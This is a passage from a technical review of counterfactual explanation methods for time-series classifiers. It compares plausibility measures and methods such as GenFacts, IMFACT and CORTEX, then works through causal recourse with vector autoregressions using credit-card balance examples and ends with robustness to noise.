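| Autocorrelation | Compares the rhythm with that of the original series | Penalises a change of rhythm that the new class requires |
| Outlier detector | Learns from real series and flags unusual ones | Misses faults in properties it does not use |
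| Distance to neighbours | Averages the distance to similar real series of the desired class | Penalises rare but real patterns |
| Reconstruction error | Compresses the series with a neural network, rebuilds it and measures the difference | Misses unrealistic series that the network rebuilds well |

The isolation forest, a common outlier detector, splits the data at random values until each example is alone. An example that needs only a few splits counts as unusual. The network in the last row is an autoencoder. Its encoder turns a series into a short list of numbers, and its decoder turns the list back into a series.

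The measures can disagree, as results from Kostrzewa, Galus and Zięba (2026), in *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations*, show. Their method changes a series gradually, with penalties for large changes and for a low probability of the desired class. A further penalty is the dynamic time warping distance to the ten nearest series of that class. The ordinary version of this distance takes the minimum over all alignments, which is awkward for gradient methods because the best alignment can switch suddenly. They replace the minimum with a smooth approximation,

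$$-\gamma \log \sum_i e^{-a_i/\gamma},$$

where the $a_i$ are the costs of the alignments. For two alignments with costs 1 and 2, the result is 0.69 at $\gamma = 1$ and 1.00 at $\gamma = 0.1$, so a smaller $\gamma$ brings it closer to the true minimum.

On the Epilepsy dataset, an isolation forest classified every counterfactual as normal, both for the new method and for M-CELS, which copies values from a nearest unlike neighbour at influential time points. Yet the average distance to the ten neighbours was 3.4 for the new method and 19.2 for M-CELS. On GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, the isolation forest also classified all of Glacier's results as normal, but none of them had changed the prediction. A method can evidently get a perfect score from the isolation forest by barely changing a real series.

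The method of Kostrzewa and colleagues had the lowest distance on seven of eight datasets, which they acknowledge is to be expected because the method minimises nearly the same quantity. The gain in plausibility came with larger changes. On the simulated shapes of CBF, the summed absolute change was 9.9, compared with 1.5 for M-CELS, although M-CELS changed the prediction in only 23% of cases. In plots of two CBF examples, the small changes made by Glacier and M-CELS looked more like adversarial attacks (tiny disturbances that fool a classifier) than a change from one shape to another.

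### GenFacts: searching among generated series

*GenFacts* (Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2025) uses a variational autoencoder, which arranges its latent vectors so that typical series lie near zero and nearby vectors give similar series. Each latent vector is a list of 40 numbers representing one series. Training also pulls series of the same class together, pushes different classes apart, and checks that the classifier gives a rebuilt series the same prediction as the original.

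To explain a prediction, GenFacts keeps the trained networks fixed and searches for a latent vector $z$. If $D(z)$ is the series that the decoder produces from $z$, the search minimises

$$-\log P(y' \mid D(z)) + 0.5\,\lVert D(z)-x\rVert^2 + 0.001\,\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

The loss penalises a low probability of the desired class $y'$, distance from the original $x$, and distance from the region where typical series lie. The search starts from the average latent vector of several neighbours in the desired class, so it begins with a realistic series and moves towards the original. This succeeded more often and was faster than starting from the original.

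The main test used radar recordings of five hand gestures. A radar measures both the distance of a hand and its speed, which is the rate at which that distance changes. If a method edits one channel and leaves the other, it describes a hand that has speed but stays at the same distance, or one that changes distance with no speed. The decoder can learn the relationship between the two channels from the data, but no equation enforces it.

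Seifi and colleagues counted a result as plausible if a group of isolation forests rated it normal and it was no further from the training data than 90% of training pairs are from each other. They applied both tests to a summary of each series, containing averages, changes over time and correlations, and used the same summaries to measure how much each series had been changed. They also asked five evaluators whether each counterfactual for an ambiguous diagonal swipe clearly showed how to correct the gesture. The four methods in this table always reached the desired class.

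| Method | Plausible | Rated interpretable | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSEvo | 3.1% | 3.4% | 50.6 |
| CoMTE | 68.8% | 38.6% | 63.4 |
| Multi-SpaCE | 71.9% | 5.5% | 28.8 |
| GenFacts | 87.5% | 90.4% | 97.5 |

GenFacts made the largest changes of the four methods and got by far the best ratings, which is evidence against using small distances as a stand-in for readability. But the plausibility measure did not predict the ratings well either. Multi-SpaCE scored within 16 percentage points of GenFacts on plausibility but 85 points below it in the evaluators' ratings. These ratings are a narrow basis for conclusions because they come from five people and cover one kind of gesture. Nobody rated the handwritten letters, the paper's second example.

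The result depends partly on the last term of the objective, not only on the decoder. When Seifi and colleagues removed that term, plausibility fell from 87.5% to 68.8%, the same as for CoMTE, which uses no generative model. A decoder can evidently still produce unrealistic series if the search reaches regions where it had little training data.

### ConceptCF and IMFACT: changing components of the signal

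Another way to keep a series coherent is to split it into components that span its whole length, change one of them and add them back together. For example, the signal $(10,14,10,6,10,14,10,6)$ oscillates around a mean of 10 with an amplitude of 4. Halving the amplitude gives $(10,12,10,8,10,12,10,8)$. This changes four values but keeps the mean and the period, and one sentence is enough to explain the change. Lowering just one peak from 14 to 12 would change only one value but make the wave irregular.

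Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptCF*, split a series $x$ over times $t$ as follows:

$$x = \text{trend}\cdot t + \text{bias} + \text{scale}\cdot(\text{slow part} + \text{variance}\cdot\text{fast part}).$$

The bias is the mean, the scale is the largest amplitude, and the variance describes how strongly the fast part fluctuates at each moment. A genetic algorithm starts from the nearest unlike neighbour and varies the components. It adds random noise to single numbers such as the scale, within the range seen in the training data. To change the slow part or any other sequence, it swaps in the whole corresponding sequence from a real series, because noise would add fast fluctuations to the slow part. The unchanged neighbour stays among the candidates, so the algorithm always has at least one valid answer.

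In an example with accelerometer data, the model would have predicted "sit" instead of "walk" if the scale had been lower and the bias had shifted. Jutte and colleagues interpret the bias as the orientation of the device. The explanation is easy to understand and shows that the model relies on amplitude and orientation. A weakness of the approach is that changing only the scale and bias leaves a fainter rhythm of steps in the signal, so the result may not look much like a recording of someone sitting down.

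Here plausibility is the increase in an autoencoder's reconstruction error from the original series to the counterfactual, divided by the largest error in the training data. Lower scores are better. If the error rises from 2 to 5 and the largest training error is 6, the score is 0.5. Using the increase means that a counterfactual is not penalised just because the original series was unusual.

Across five datasets, ConceptCF tied for second on this measure with Native Guide, behind Glacier. On the accelerometer data, the scores were 0.24 for Glacier, 0.72 for ConceptCF, 0.77 for Native Guide and 2.64 for the optimisation method of Wachter and colleagues. Glacier has an advantage because it searches in the latent space of the autoencoder used to compute the score. ConceptCF ranked first on sparsity, but the sparsity scores are only roughly comparable because Jutte and colleagues counted changed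 components for their own method, segments for Native Guide and single time points for Glacier. They did not test whether people find the components easier to understand.

Vibrations call for a different decomposition, because their rhythm often changes over time. Schlegel, Rakuschek and colleagues (2026), in *IMFACT*, use empirical mode decomposition, which finds the components in the signal itself:

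1. Draw one smooth curve through the local peaks of the signal and another through the troughs.
2. Subtract the average of the two curves, and repeat until what remains swings evenly around zero. This is the fastest component, or intrinsic mode function.
3. Subtract it from the signal and start again to find the next slower one, until only a trend remains.

IMFACT splits the original series and its nearest unlike neighbour into a trend and slower and faster components. It keeps the original's trend and replaces its other components one at a time with the neighbour's component of the same rank, stopping when the prediction changes. For example, suppose the original has the trend $(4,5,6,7)$, the slow component $(0,2,0,-2)$ and the fast component $(1,-1,1,-1)$, which add up to $(5,6,7,4)$. If the neighbour's fast component is $(3,-3,3,-3)$, swapping it in gives $(7,4,9,2)$. Every value changes,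 but only because the fast component is three times as strong.

The tests covered 50 vibration recordings from an electric drive, some with faults, and 50 recordings of fruit fly wing beats. Range here means the share of values within the desired class's range, and autocorrelation measures how similar the rhythm remains to the original's.

| Data | Method | Validity | Range | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
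| Drive | IMFACT | 100% | 0.939 | 0.685 |
| Drive | Native Guide | 100% | 0.922 | 0.837 |
| Drive | Glacier | 100% | 0.936 | 0.960 |
| Fruit flies | IMFACT | 100% | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Fruit flies | Native Guide | 100% | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Fruit flies | Glacier | 36% | 0.198 | 0.174 |

On the drive data, IMFACT kept about 94% of values in range but lost much of the original rhythm, which a range check alone would have missed. The low autocorrelation is a concern for a method meant to preserve the structure of oscillating signals, but it is not necessarily a fault. A damaged bearing vibrates differently from a healthy one, so a convincing change from "faulty" to "healthy" has to alter the rhythm. Checking whether the new rhythm is realistic would require comparing it with other recordings of the desired class.

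The order of the swaps also matters. Starting with the slowest components and drawing on three neighbours raised the autocorrelation on the drive data to 0.886 and kept slightly more values in range. Schlegel and colleagues also point out that components of the same rank need not describe the same physical process in two recordings. For example, the third fastest component may be a bearing's vibration in one recording and a mixture of two vibrations in the other, and swapping them would then produce a combination that no machine makes. The method so far handles only one channel. Because it never replaces the trend, it also cannot help when two classes differ only in their trend.

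### CORTEX: retrieving a real episode

The safest way to get a realistic series is to use one that was actually recorded. *COunterfactual Reasoning for Temporal EXplanations* (Zannotti, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) does this for epileptic seizure detection from an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through many electrodes. Its method, CORTEX, represents a recording as a network that changes over time. It searches for relevant past episodes and filters them by how much their structure differs from the current episode's, how far apart in time the two are, and how robust the new prediction is.

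On clinical recordings, Zannotti and colleagues report 3.73 times the validity of earlier methods and no implausible results. Validity cannot exceed 100%, so the earlier methods changed the prediction in at most about 27% of cases, which makes them a weak baseline. The design also nearly guarantees the absence of implausible results, because almost any sensible measure of plausibility should accept a real recording.

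Retrieval cannot produce a counterfactual closer to the original than the nearest suitable episode in the archive, and a patient with unusual brain activity may have no close match. The retrieved episode may also differ from the original in many ways unrelated to the prediction. Filtering by time helps reduce these differences, since two recordings from the same hour probably share more background conditions than two made a year apart.

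### Learning one policy for all inputs

Most of these methods run a new search for every series. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a single network, the actor, to propose counterfactuals. The actor takes the latent vector of a series, its current class and the desired class, and returns a new latent vector, which a decoder turns into a series. The reward is 1 if the classifier assigns this new series to the desired class and 0 if not.

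This kind of reward gives the actor little guidance. If a lender's limit is £5,000, lowering a debt from £5,600 to £5,500 leaves the reward at 0, even though the change is in the right direction. A second network, the critic, therefore learns to predict the reward from past attempts. Its predictions rise gradually, say from 0.2 to 0.3, which gives the actor a gradient to follow. A penalty for distance from the original series limits the changes. After 50,000 training steps, the actor can produce a counterfactual for each new series in one pass through the network.

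On 13 datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series, the method changed the prediction in 95% of cases on average. Two rival methods often reached nearly 100% but fell below 70% on some datasets, and Glacier fell to zero on some. Li and colleagues measured plausibility with three outlier detectors trained on the original data, where lower scores are better. The method's average scores were about 0.15 with an isolation forest and close to 0 with the other two. The rival methods' scores with the isolation forest ranged from 0 to 1.

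The summed changes were larger than for methods that edit the series directly, because the decoder spreads a change over many time points. The largest change at any single point was similar to that of most other methods. On GunPoint, the counterfactuals kept the rise and fall of the arm movement better than those from the other methods. Small distortions remained, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the autoencoder.

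The reward does not favour realistic series, so realism has to come from the decoder and from the way the actor learns. When Li and colleagues stopped reusing stored attempts during training, most results still reached the desired class, but their outlier scores rose and varied much more. The method has a clearer advantage in speed on the largest datasets, where it took the least total time, including training. On small datasets such as Coffee, which has 28 test series, training makes it slower overall.

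### Typical of the data but out of reach

All of these methods compare a changed series with series from other people, machines or days. But recourse depends on whether the person seeking it could have produced the changed series. Suppose the borrower from the earlier example, who has a debt of £6,000 and a £500 car repair in month 2, can repay at most £500 a month.

| Debt in pounds | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
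|---|---|---|---|
| Record of another customer | 5,400 | 5,200 | 5,000 |
| The borrower, repaying 500 a month | 5,500 | 5,500 | 5,000 |

The other customer started with £5,600, repaid £200 a month and had no repair. This record falls steadily, contains no jumps and belongs to a real person who got the loan, so it should pass every measure described above. To match it, the borrower would have had to repay £600 in month 1 and £700 in month 2, which she can't afford. The record she could have reached stays flat for a month and then drops, so an outlier detector might well rate it as the more unusual of the two.

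The two requirements can be written side by side. Let $u$ stand for the borrower's own circumstances, including her starting debt and the repair, and let $F(a,u)$ be the record that results from her actions $a$. A plausibility measure estimates whether $x'$ is likely among people who get the loan, that is, whether $p(x' \mid y')$ is high. A record is within her reach only if

$$x' = F(a,u) \quad \text{for some } a \in A(x),$$

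where $A(x)$ is the set of actions open to her, as before.

Comparing her only with customers who have the same history would remove many unreachable records, but it still would not tell her what to do. A generative model could learn how debts usually develop after a start at £6,000 and a repair in month 2, and would then no longer suggest £5,400 for month 1. But if most customers with her history who got down to £5,000 had received money from relatives, the model's output would correctly reflect that typical course and be of no use to someone without such relatives.

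Plausibility limits which results are worth considering, but it does not show what would cause them. Schlegel and Seidl similarly call it infeasible to change an effect without changing its cause. Seifi and colleagues leave counterfactuals that account for causes to future work.

Someone who is only debugging a model may not need a counterfactual that the monitored system could have produced. An engineer who wants to know why a classifier reported a fault in a drive needs a realistic recording that would have been classified as healthy, even if this drive could not have produced it. The recording is useful if the classifier will receive similar signals in use. If a harmless detail changes the classification, the engineer has found an error worth fixing.

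Sometimes an engineer can do without plausibility too. If a tiny, unnatural disturbance changes the prediction, the model is fragile, which matters if sensors are noisy or someone might tamper with them. A realistic counterfactual from a generative model can hide what the classifier relies on, since the decoder may smooth or reshape parts of the signal that did not affect the prediction. Passing the original through the encoder and decoder with no other change helps identify these alterations, because any difference in the output comes from the autoencoder and not from the change of class.

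## How an intervention changes later time steps

Whether a person could have produced an edited record depends on how each action affects later values. Editing the record directly leaves out these effects, so the smallest edit can be a poor guide to how much the person has to do and when.

### A card balance over four months

Suppose a borrower pays off a fifth of her credit card balance every month and then puts £2,000 of new spending on the card. In thousands of pounds, her balance in month $t$ is

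$$x_t = 0.8\,x_{t-1} + u_t,$$

where the noise term $u_t$ is whatever that month adds, here always 2. Her balance was 10 before the record starts, and it is 10 in each of the four recorded months. A lender approves applicants whose mean balance over the four months is at most 9, so the total has to fall from 40 to 36.

An edit has to remove 4 in total, wherever it falls. It can lower one month by 4 or every month by 1.

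Now suppose she spends less in a single month, which is a one-time change to $u_t$. Spending 1 less in month 1 lowers the balance by 1 that month, 0.8 the next, then 0.64 and 0.512. These reductions total 2.952, so spending $4/2.952 = 1.36$ less is enough for a total reduction of 4.

| Month of the push | Total effect of a push of 1 | Push needed | Resulting balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.952 | 1.36 | 8.64, 8.92, 9.13, 9.31 |
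| 2 | 2.44 | 1.64 | 10, 8.36, 8.69, 8.95 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.22 | 10, 10, 7.78, 8.22 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 10, 10, 10, 6 |

The push equals the edit only in month 4, when the record has no later months for it to affect. In months 3 and 4 she would also need to make an extra repayment, because the push is larger than her monthly spending of 2.

The calculation also works in reverse, from an edited record to the actions behind it. If an edit changes the value in month $t$ by $e_t$, the push required in that month is

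$$p_t = e_t - 0.8\,e_{t-1}.$$

The edited record (10, 6, 10, 10) changes one balance but requires two actions, a push of −4 in month 2 and a push of +3.2 in month 3. The borrower would have to pay off an extra £4,000 and then borrow an extra £3,200 to bring her balance back to 10. If she took only the first action, her balances would be 10, 6, 6.8 and 7.44. Their mean is 7.56, far lower than the lender requires.

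Edits of equal size can therefore require very different amounts of action. Lowering every month to 9 also removes 4 in total, but it takes a push of −1 in month 1 and −0.2 in each later month, which add up to 1.6 in absolute size. Producing the record (10, 6, 10, 10) takes 7.2.

A late push is sometimes better than an early one. If the lender looked only at the last balance and required it to be at most 9, the edit and a push in month 4 would both have to be 1. A push in month 1 would have to be $1/0.512 = 1.95$, because almost half of its effect would fade by month 4.

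### Systems that compensate

In some systems, changing one value moves the next in the opposite direction. Suppose the series is a household's monthly spending in hundreds of pounds, and the household postpones some purchases when it cuts back. Every £100 it cuts in one month adds £50 to its spending in the next. The equation becomes $x_t = -0.5\,x_{t-1} + u_t$, and with $u_t = 15$ it again produces 10, 10, 10, 10.

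A push of 1 in month 1 now lowers the total by only $1 - 0.5 + 0.25 - 0.125 = 0.625$. To remove 4 from the total, the household has to cut its month 1 spending by 6.4, which is more than the edit. Spending over the four months is then 3.6, 13.2, 8.4 and 10.8. The best timing also changes. The required push is 5.33 in month 2, 8 in month 3 and 4 in month 4, so the last month now needs the smallest push and month 3 the largest.

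If a push of 1 changes the quantity the lender measures by more in total than an edit of 1 would, recourse requires a push smaller than the edit. Otherwise, the push must be at least as large as the edit.

In the static loan example from Plečko and colleagues, extra income leads to extra spending. The applicant is 0.5 short of the required difference between income and spending, and the larger the share of a raise she spends, the larger the raise has to be. With time steps, the raise she needs also depends on when she applies. Suppose she spends 80% of any raise, but only from the following month on. A raise of 0.5 lifts the difference to the required 1 in the first month, and the lender approves her. A month later her spending has risen by 0.4, so the difference is down to 0.6 and the lender would refuse her.

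### One push, a sustained push and a held value

"Reduce the balance by £1,000" can mean at least three things. The borrower could spend £1,000 less in one month, spend £1,000 less every month, or make whatever changes are needed each month to hold the balance at £9,000. Her balance after one month would be the same in all three cases.

| Balance in thousands of pounds | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Long run |
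|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One push of −1 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.36 | 9.49 | 10 |
| A push of −1 every month | 9 | 8.2 | 7.56 | 7.05 | 5 |
| Held at 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The single push fades. The sustained push builds up, because each month adds a new reduction to what remains of the earlier ones. A push of $\delta$ in every month eventually shifts the balance by

$$\delta\,(1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots) = \frac{\delta}{1-0.8} = 5\delta.$$

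To bring the balance from 10 to 9 in the long run, she only has to spend £200 less a month.

Holding a balance fixed is a hard intervention repeated at every time step. The balance no longer depends on the previous balance or on that month's noise term. If a borrower has to pay £1,000 for a car repair, a plan to spend £200 less a month allows her balance to rise, but a plan to hold it at £9,000 requires her to find the £1,000 at once. The advice "keep your balance at £9,000" is therefore much more demanding than it appears in months without unexpected expenses.

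### Causal inference with vector autoregressions

Most records have several channels that affect one another. A vector autoregression (VAR), a standard model in econometrics, gives the current value of every channel as a weighted sum of recent values of all channels, plus noise:

$$X_t = c + \sum_{k=1}^{p} A_k X_{t-k} + u_t.$$

Here $X_t$ lists all channels at time $t$, $c$ is a constant, and the matrix $A_k$ holds the weights for values $k$ steps back. The card balance is the simplest case, with one channel, one step back and a weight of 0.8.

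Econometric work usually treats an intervention in such a model as a one-off shock whose effect fades. *A Practical Approach to Causal Inference over Time* (Cinquini, Beretta and colleagues, 2024) defines two interventions that last. An additive intervention adds a fixed amount $F$ at every step from some time onwards, like the sustained push above. A forcing intervention adds $F(\hat{X} - X_t)$, which pulls a channel towards a target $\hat{X}$. A larger $F$ holds the channel closer to the target. For the card balance and a target of 9, the long-run balance is $(2 + 9F)/(0.2 + F)$, or 9.17 for $F = 1$ and 9.02 for $F = 10$. With $F = 1$, an unexpected expense also raises that month's balance by only half as much as it would without the intervention.

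In a VAR, abduction computes the noise terms of a particular case by subtracting the model's predictions from the recorded values. Running the equation forward with these noise terms and no intervention returns the original record exactly.

#### When a model without time is enough

Causal recourse for tabular data uses a structural causal model that does not represent time. Cinquini and colleagues work out when such a model gives correct results for a process that unfolds over time.

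It can fail even in very simple cases. Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf (2018), in *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series*, studied a system of this kind, which Cinquini and colleagues illustrate with

$$X_t = \varepsilon^x_t, \qquad Y_t = 0.5\,X_{t-1} + \varepsilon^y_t,$$

where the $\varepsilon$ terms are independent noise. $X$ causes $Y$, but only one step later, and by then $X$ has a new and unrelated value. A table that records both at the same moment shows no correlation between them. No ordinary structural causal model of that table can match this lack of correlation and also predict that a lasting increase in $X$ would raise $Y$.

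The way out is to look at long stretches instead of single moments. Cinquini and colleagues add up each channel's deviations from its mean over $t$ steps and divide by $\sqrt{t}$. Over a long stretch, nearly every change in $X$ has had time to reach $Y$, so the two sums are correlated. They prove that for a stable VAR these sums approach the solution of a linear structural causal model,

$$\tilde{X} = (A_1 + \dots + A_p)\,\tilde{X} + \tilde{u},$$

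which has the same causal graph and responds to lasting interventions in the same way. In the example it gives $\tilde{Y} = 0.5\,\tilde{X}$ plus noise, as one would hope. For the card balance, the timeless equation is $x = 0.8x + u$, so $x = 5u$. Lowering $u$ from 2 to 1.8 lowers the balance from 10 to 9, the same result as for the sustained push.

A model without time can therefore predict where a lasting change leads, but not how long it takes. If the borrower spends £200 less each month, her balance after four months is still 9.41, and nine tenths of the change takes 11 months. In Beretta's much slower example, if a government could fix the number of births per year, the population would have the same number of people at every age only after about 110 years. The changes in the population during those years are what matter for pensions and the workforce.

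#### Stability

The theorem requires a stable process, one in which the effect of any shock dies out. With one channel and one step back, this means that the weight lies strictly between −1 and 1. With several channels, every eigenvalue of $A_1$ must be smaller than 1 in absolute value. (Eigenvalues are the factors by which the matrix stretches certain combinations of channels at each step.)

This excludes some ordinary cases. The borrower in the first example, who repaid £300 a month, carries her whole debt into the next month, so the weight is exactly 1. If she repays an extra £200 every month, her debt falls by a further £200 each month and does not settle at a new level. We can still calculate her debt month by month, but it has no equilibrium for a timeless model to describe.

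A sustained push never makes a stable VAR unstable, because it leaves the weights alone. Holding a channel can. Cinquini and colleagues use a system with two channels:

$$X^{(1)}_t = -0.71\,X^{(2)}_{t-1}, \qquad X^{(2)}_t = 0.71\,X^{(1)}_{t-1} + 1.41\,X^{(2)}_{t-1},$$

plus noise. Left alone, it is stable, because the first channel counteracts the growth of the second. If someone holds the first channel at zero, the second grows by 41% per step, and a deviation of 1 becomes 4 after four steps. The physical counterpart is a stick balanced on a moving cart, which falls if someone stops the cart. A household that works extra hours whenever its debt grows has a similar loop, and advice to keep its hours constant could take away what had kept the debt under control. If no channel affects its own causes, even through a detour, holding a channel does not make a stable VAR unstable.

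#### The evidence

The main test of interventions used simulated loan applicants with seven variables, including expertise, income, savings and a credit score. In the simulation, 95% of an applicant's expertise carried over to the next step, so by the formula above a sustained push of 0.2 eventually adds 4 to expertise. Cinquini and colleagues fitted a VAR to 100 observations and predicted how intervening on expertise would change the credit score. Ten steps ahead, the average percentage error was 0.8% for the sustained push and 5.8% for the forcing intervention. With 500 observations, the absolute errors fell by more than half. The zero error one step ahead is weak evidence of accuracy, since expertise takes at least three steps to affect the score.

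These results are good, but the conditions were favourable. A VAR generated the data, so the fitted model had the right form, and the researchers compared it with no other method because they found none that could estimate such effects. They also fitted the model to real population figures from 50 high-income countries. Its forecasts were about as accurate as the best neural network's at one year ahead and slightly less accurate at five. But accurate forecasts of an undisturbed system do not test predictions about interventions, and nobody can observe what would have happened in those countries with more births or more migration.

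The simulated applicants illustrate a problem for any method that uses only a person's latest values. Two of them had similar credit scores but different histories when the intervention on expertise began. One was perhaps going to cross the threshold without the intervention, and the other might not cross it even with the intervention. A VAR takes recent history into account.

### Neural networks with built-in abduction

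A VAR is linear, but breathing signals and electrocardiograms generally are not. Yan and Wang (2023) built abduction into a neural network for such signals in *Self-Interpretable Time Series Prediction with Counterfactual Explanations*. Chukwu and colleagues list 21 counterfactual methods for time series and classify only this one, CounTS, as causal.

Yan and Wang start from a 60-year-old whose breathing signal a model classifies as "awake". Older people tend to breathe less regularly at night and are awake more, so age affects both the signal and the sleep stage. A method that looks for whatever change produces "deep sleep" may suggest being 50. CounTS avoids this in three steps:

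1. From the signal and its predicted class, infer the hidden influences on both. Some are global and stay the same throughout the recording, such as age, and others are local and may vary over time.
2. Keep these influences fixed.
3. Adjust the signal gradually until the network predicts the desired class.

CounTS starts with abduction, but its third step searches for a replacement for the entire signal instead of changing one value and calculating the effect on later ones. No equation in the model connects one value of the signal to the next, so if CounTS were applied to the card balance, it could keep the borrower's age fixed and still propose (10, 6, 10, 10).

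The experiments did not test propagation either. In the first, the input was 12 independent random numbers, of which only the first six affected the class. The main measure was the average change to the six relevant numbers divided by the average change to the six irrelevant ones. CounTS scored 1.33, ahead of the generative method CounteRGAN at 1.25 and the optimisation of Wachter and colleagues at 1.21. Even at 1.33, the irrelevant numbers changed about three quarters as much as the relevant ones. CounTS reached the desired class in 70% of cases, and Wachter's optimisation in 78%. Yan and Wang attribute the gap to the fixed hidden influences, which restrict the search.

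A second test used three-channel series with sudden spikes, and the methods had to remove early spikes and create a later one. The spikes were added to finished series, so removing one did not change later values. CounTS again made fewer unwanted changes than the other methods but ended further from the desired prediction.

The third test used breathing signals from more than 5,000 people in three sleep studies. Each input consisted of two consecutive 30-second segments, and the task was to change the predicted sleep stage of the second while leaving the first alone. The ratio of wanted to unwanted change averaged 1.34 for CounTS, 1.18 for CounteRGAN and 1.16 for the optimisation, and all three reached the desired class in 87% to 90% of cases. In one recording, CounTS made the second segment more regular and kept the seven breaths of the first, while CounteRGAN changed the number of breaths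 in the first to eight. An action in the second segment should leave the past unchanged, but its effect on a third segment remains unknown.

Unlike the earlier approach, a later method, *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), carries a change forward to later time steps. It represents a series as a small number of hidden factors at each time step and learns how they depend on earlier factors and on one another. To construct a counterfactual, it recovers the noise terms of all factors, sets one factor at one time step to a new value, keeps the other noise terms and recalculates everything downstream. Factors at earlier time steps stay the same, as do factors at the same time step that precede the changed one in the causal order. If the card balance were such a factor, setting month 2 to 6 would give (10, 6, 6.8, 7.44) instead of (10, 6, 10, 10). However, a learned factor may not correspond to anything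 a person can act on.

### When nobody knows the dynamics

All this requires equations for how one value affects the next, which people seldom have in practice. Plečko and colleagues consider methods that need a complete structural causal model too demanding for most applications. Lacking the equations can be a serious problem. In the card example, the record 10, 10, 10, 10 fits a weight of 0.8 with a noise term of 2 as well as it fits a weight of −0.5 with a noise term of 15, but the required push in month 1 is 1.36 with the first weight and 6.4 with the second.

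This objection is a strong reason to distrust any particular number, but it does not favour going back to edits. Reading an edit as advice also assumes an equation, one in which the weight is 0 and an action has no effect on later time steps. If the true weight is 0.8, a borrower who follows that advice and cuts 4 in month 1 cuts almost three times as much as she needs to. If it is −0.5, cutting 4 lowers the mean only to 9.375, and the lender refuses.

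Longer records, or records of many people, can narrow down the weights. Schlegel and Seidl suggest using causal discovery, which infers a causal graph from data, to find the channels that influence the outcome, and then changing only those. But regression on past values measures how well one channel predicts another. Suppose a company's profits determine how much overtime it offers this month and how large a bonus it pays next month. Overtime will predict the bonus very well, yet an employee who arranges more overtime will not get a larger bonus. If profits are missing from the data, more data of the same kind will not reveal the mistake. When channels change within the same month, researchers can separate their noise terms after choosing an order in which the channels affect one another. But they can do this for any order, so a successful separation does not show that the order is right.

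Data from actual interventions help with both problems. If some employees received extra overtime for reasons unrelated to profits, their bonuses would show whether overtime matters. In *On Counterfactual Interventions in Vector Autoregressive Models*, Butler, Iloska and Djurić (2024) fit a single VAR to data with and without interventions and calculate what other interventions in the past would have done. Lenders and hospitals may have some such data, for example from changes in repayment terms or treatment guidelines, but they cannot experiment with everything.

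Experts can supply the graph instead. Cinquini and colleagues did this for the population data. They drew the arrows by assumption and set every weight without an arrow to zero, which left fewer weights to estimate from the data. But if someone forgets an arrow, the model treats a real effect as zero. Beretta recommends combining expert knowledge with automatic discovery.

When a model omits a cause that drifts over time, the relationship between the remaining variables can also appear to change, even if the equation relating them is correct. In Beretta's climate example, the apparent link between emissions and temperature may differ between periods because of solar activity, volcanoes and ocean currents. Such a system may still be predictable, but a model without these factors supports only weak claims about the effects of an intervention.

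Even a correct graph and perfect experiments are not always enough to determine what would happen to one individual. Plečko and colleagues construct two models in which an action $X$ is either 0 or 1 and the lender approves if $W$ is at least 1. In the first model, $W = X + U$, where $U$ is noise distributed symmetrically around zero. The second is identical except that the noise changes sign when $X = 1$, so that $W = 1 - U$. Both models produce the same data, even in an experiment that assigns $X$ at random. But if a person with $X = 0$ and $W = -0.5$ takes the action, the first model predicts $W = 0.5$ and a refusal, while the second predicts $W = 1.5$ and an approval. A VAR avoids the ambiguity by assuming that noise is added, as in the first model, which may be reasonable for a card balance.

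VARs also assume linearity. They can approximate the correlations of a very wide class of stationary processes, but Beretta points out that this can miss how a process works. The example is a particle that moves at random between walls at −1 and 1, bouncing off them. If the particle is at 0.9, a push of 0.3 sends it into the wall at 1 and back to 0.8, whereas a linear model without the wall predicts 1.2. Credit limits and minimum payments could cause similar nonlinear effects in financial records.

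A recommendation can still be useful when the dynamics are uncertain, provided it works for every plausible equation. Suppose the borrower's records show only that between 60% and 90% of a change in her balance carries over to the next month. The cut required in month 1 is then between £1,160 and £1,840, so cutting £1,840 is enough in every case and is less than half of the edit. If the data cannot rule out that she compensates later, no recommendation smaller than the edit is safe. The direction of her response therefore matters more here than its exact size, and may also be easier to establish.

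## Tests of existing methods under noise and causal checks

Even if the equations behind a person's record are right, a counterfactual can fail because a sensor reads slightly too high or the person just misses the target. Methods that look for the smallest change are especially vulnerable to such errors because the closest valid input lies on the decision boundary, where the prediction switches. If it lay well inside the region where the model predicts the desired class, it could be moved slightly towards the original without leaving that region, so it would not be the closest.

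In the card example, the smallest edit lowers the mean balance from £10,000 to the lender's limit of £9,000. Suppose each of the four recorded balances has an independent error with a standard deviation of £500, which gives the mean a standard deviation of £250. The lender then refuses the edited record half the time. Removing £5,000 in total instead of £4,000 raises the chance of approval to 84%, and removing £6,000 raises it to 98%. The same errors would almost never change the decision on the original record, because its mean is four standard deviations above the limit.

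This argument applies to distances but not to counts of changed values, because moving a value halfway back to the original does not lower the count. A method that copies whole segments or channels from real series can therefore produce counterfactuals well past the boundary.

### Noise on heart recordings

Chukwu and colleagues tested how four methods cope with noise: Native Guide, CoMTE, TSEvo and AB-CF, which replaces the segments that contribute most to the prediction. They used three sets of heart recordings (ECG200, ECG5000 and TwoLeadECG) and the three-channel Epilepsy dataset. For each dataset they drew 100 test series, requested one counterfactual per series from each method, and kept the valid ones. They then added random noise to both the originals and the counterfactuals:

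$$x_{\text{noisy}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_x).$$

Here $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the series, averaged over channels, and $\epsilon$ rises from 0 to 1.2. The noise is a fifth as variable as the signal at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and more variable at $\epsilon = 1.2$.

On ECG200, the validity of TSEvo and Native Guide counterfactuals fell below 0.4 at a noise level of 0.4, while that of the original series stayed above 0.65 even at 1.2. AB-CF's counterfactuals also deteriorated quickly. CoMTE's deteriorated gradually but were still less stable than the originals.

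The table describes the ECG200 counterfactuals before any noise was added. In cells with two numbers, the first is for changes from class 0 to class 1 and the second is for the reverse. Confidence is the model's probability for the class it predicts.

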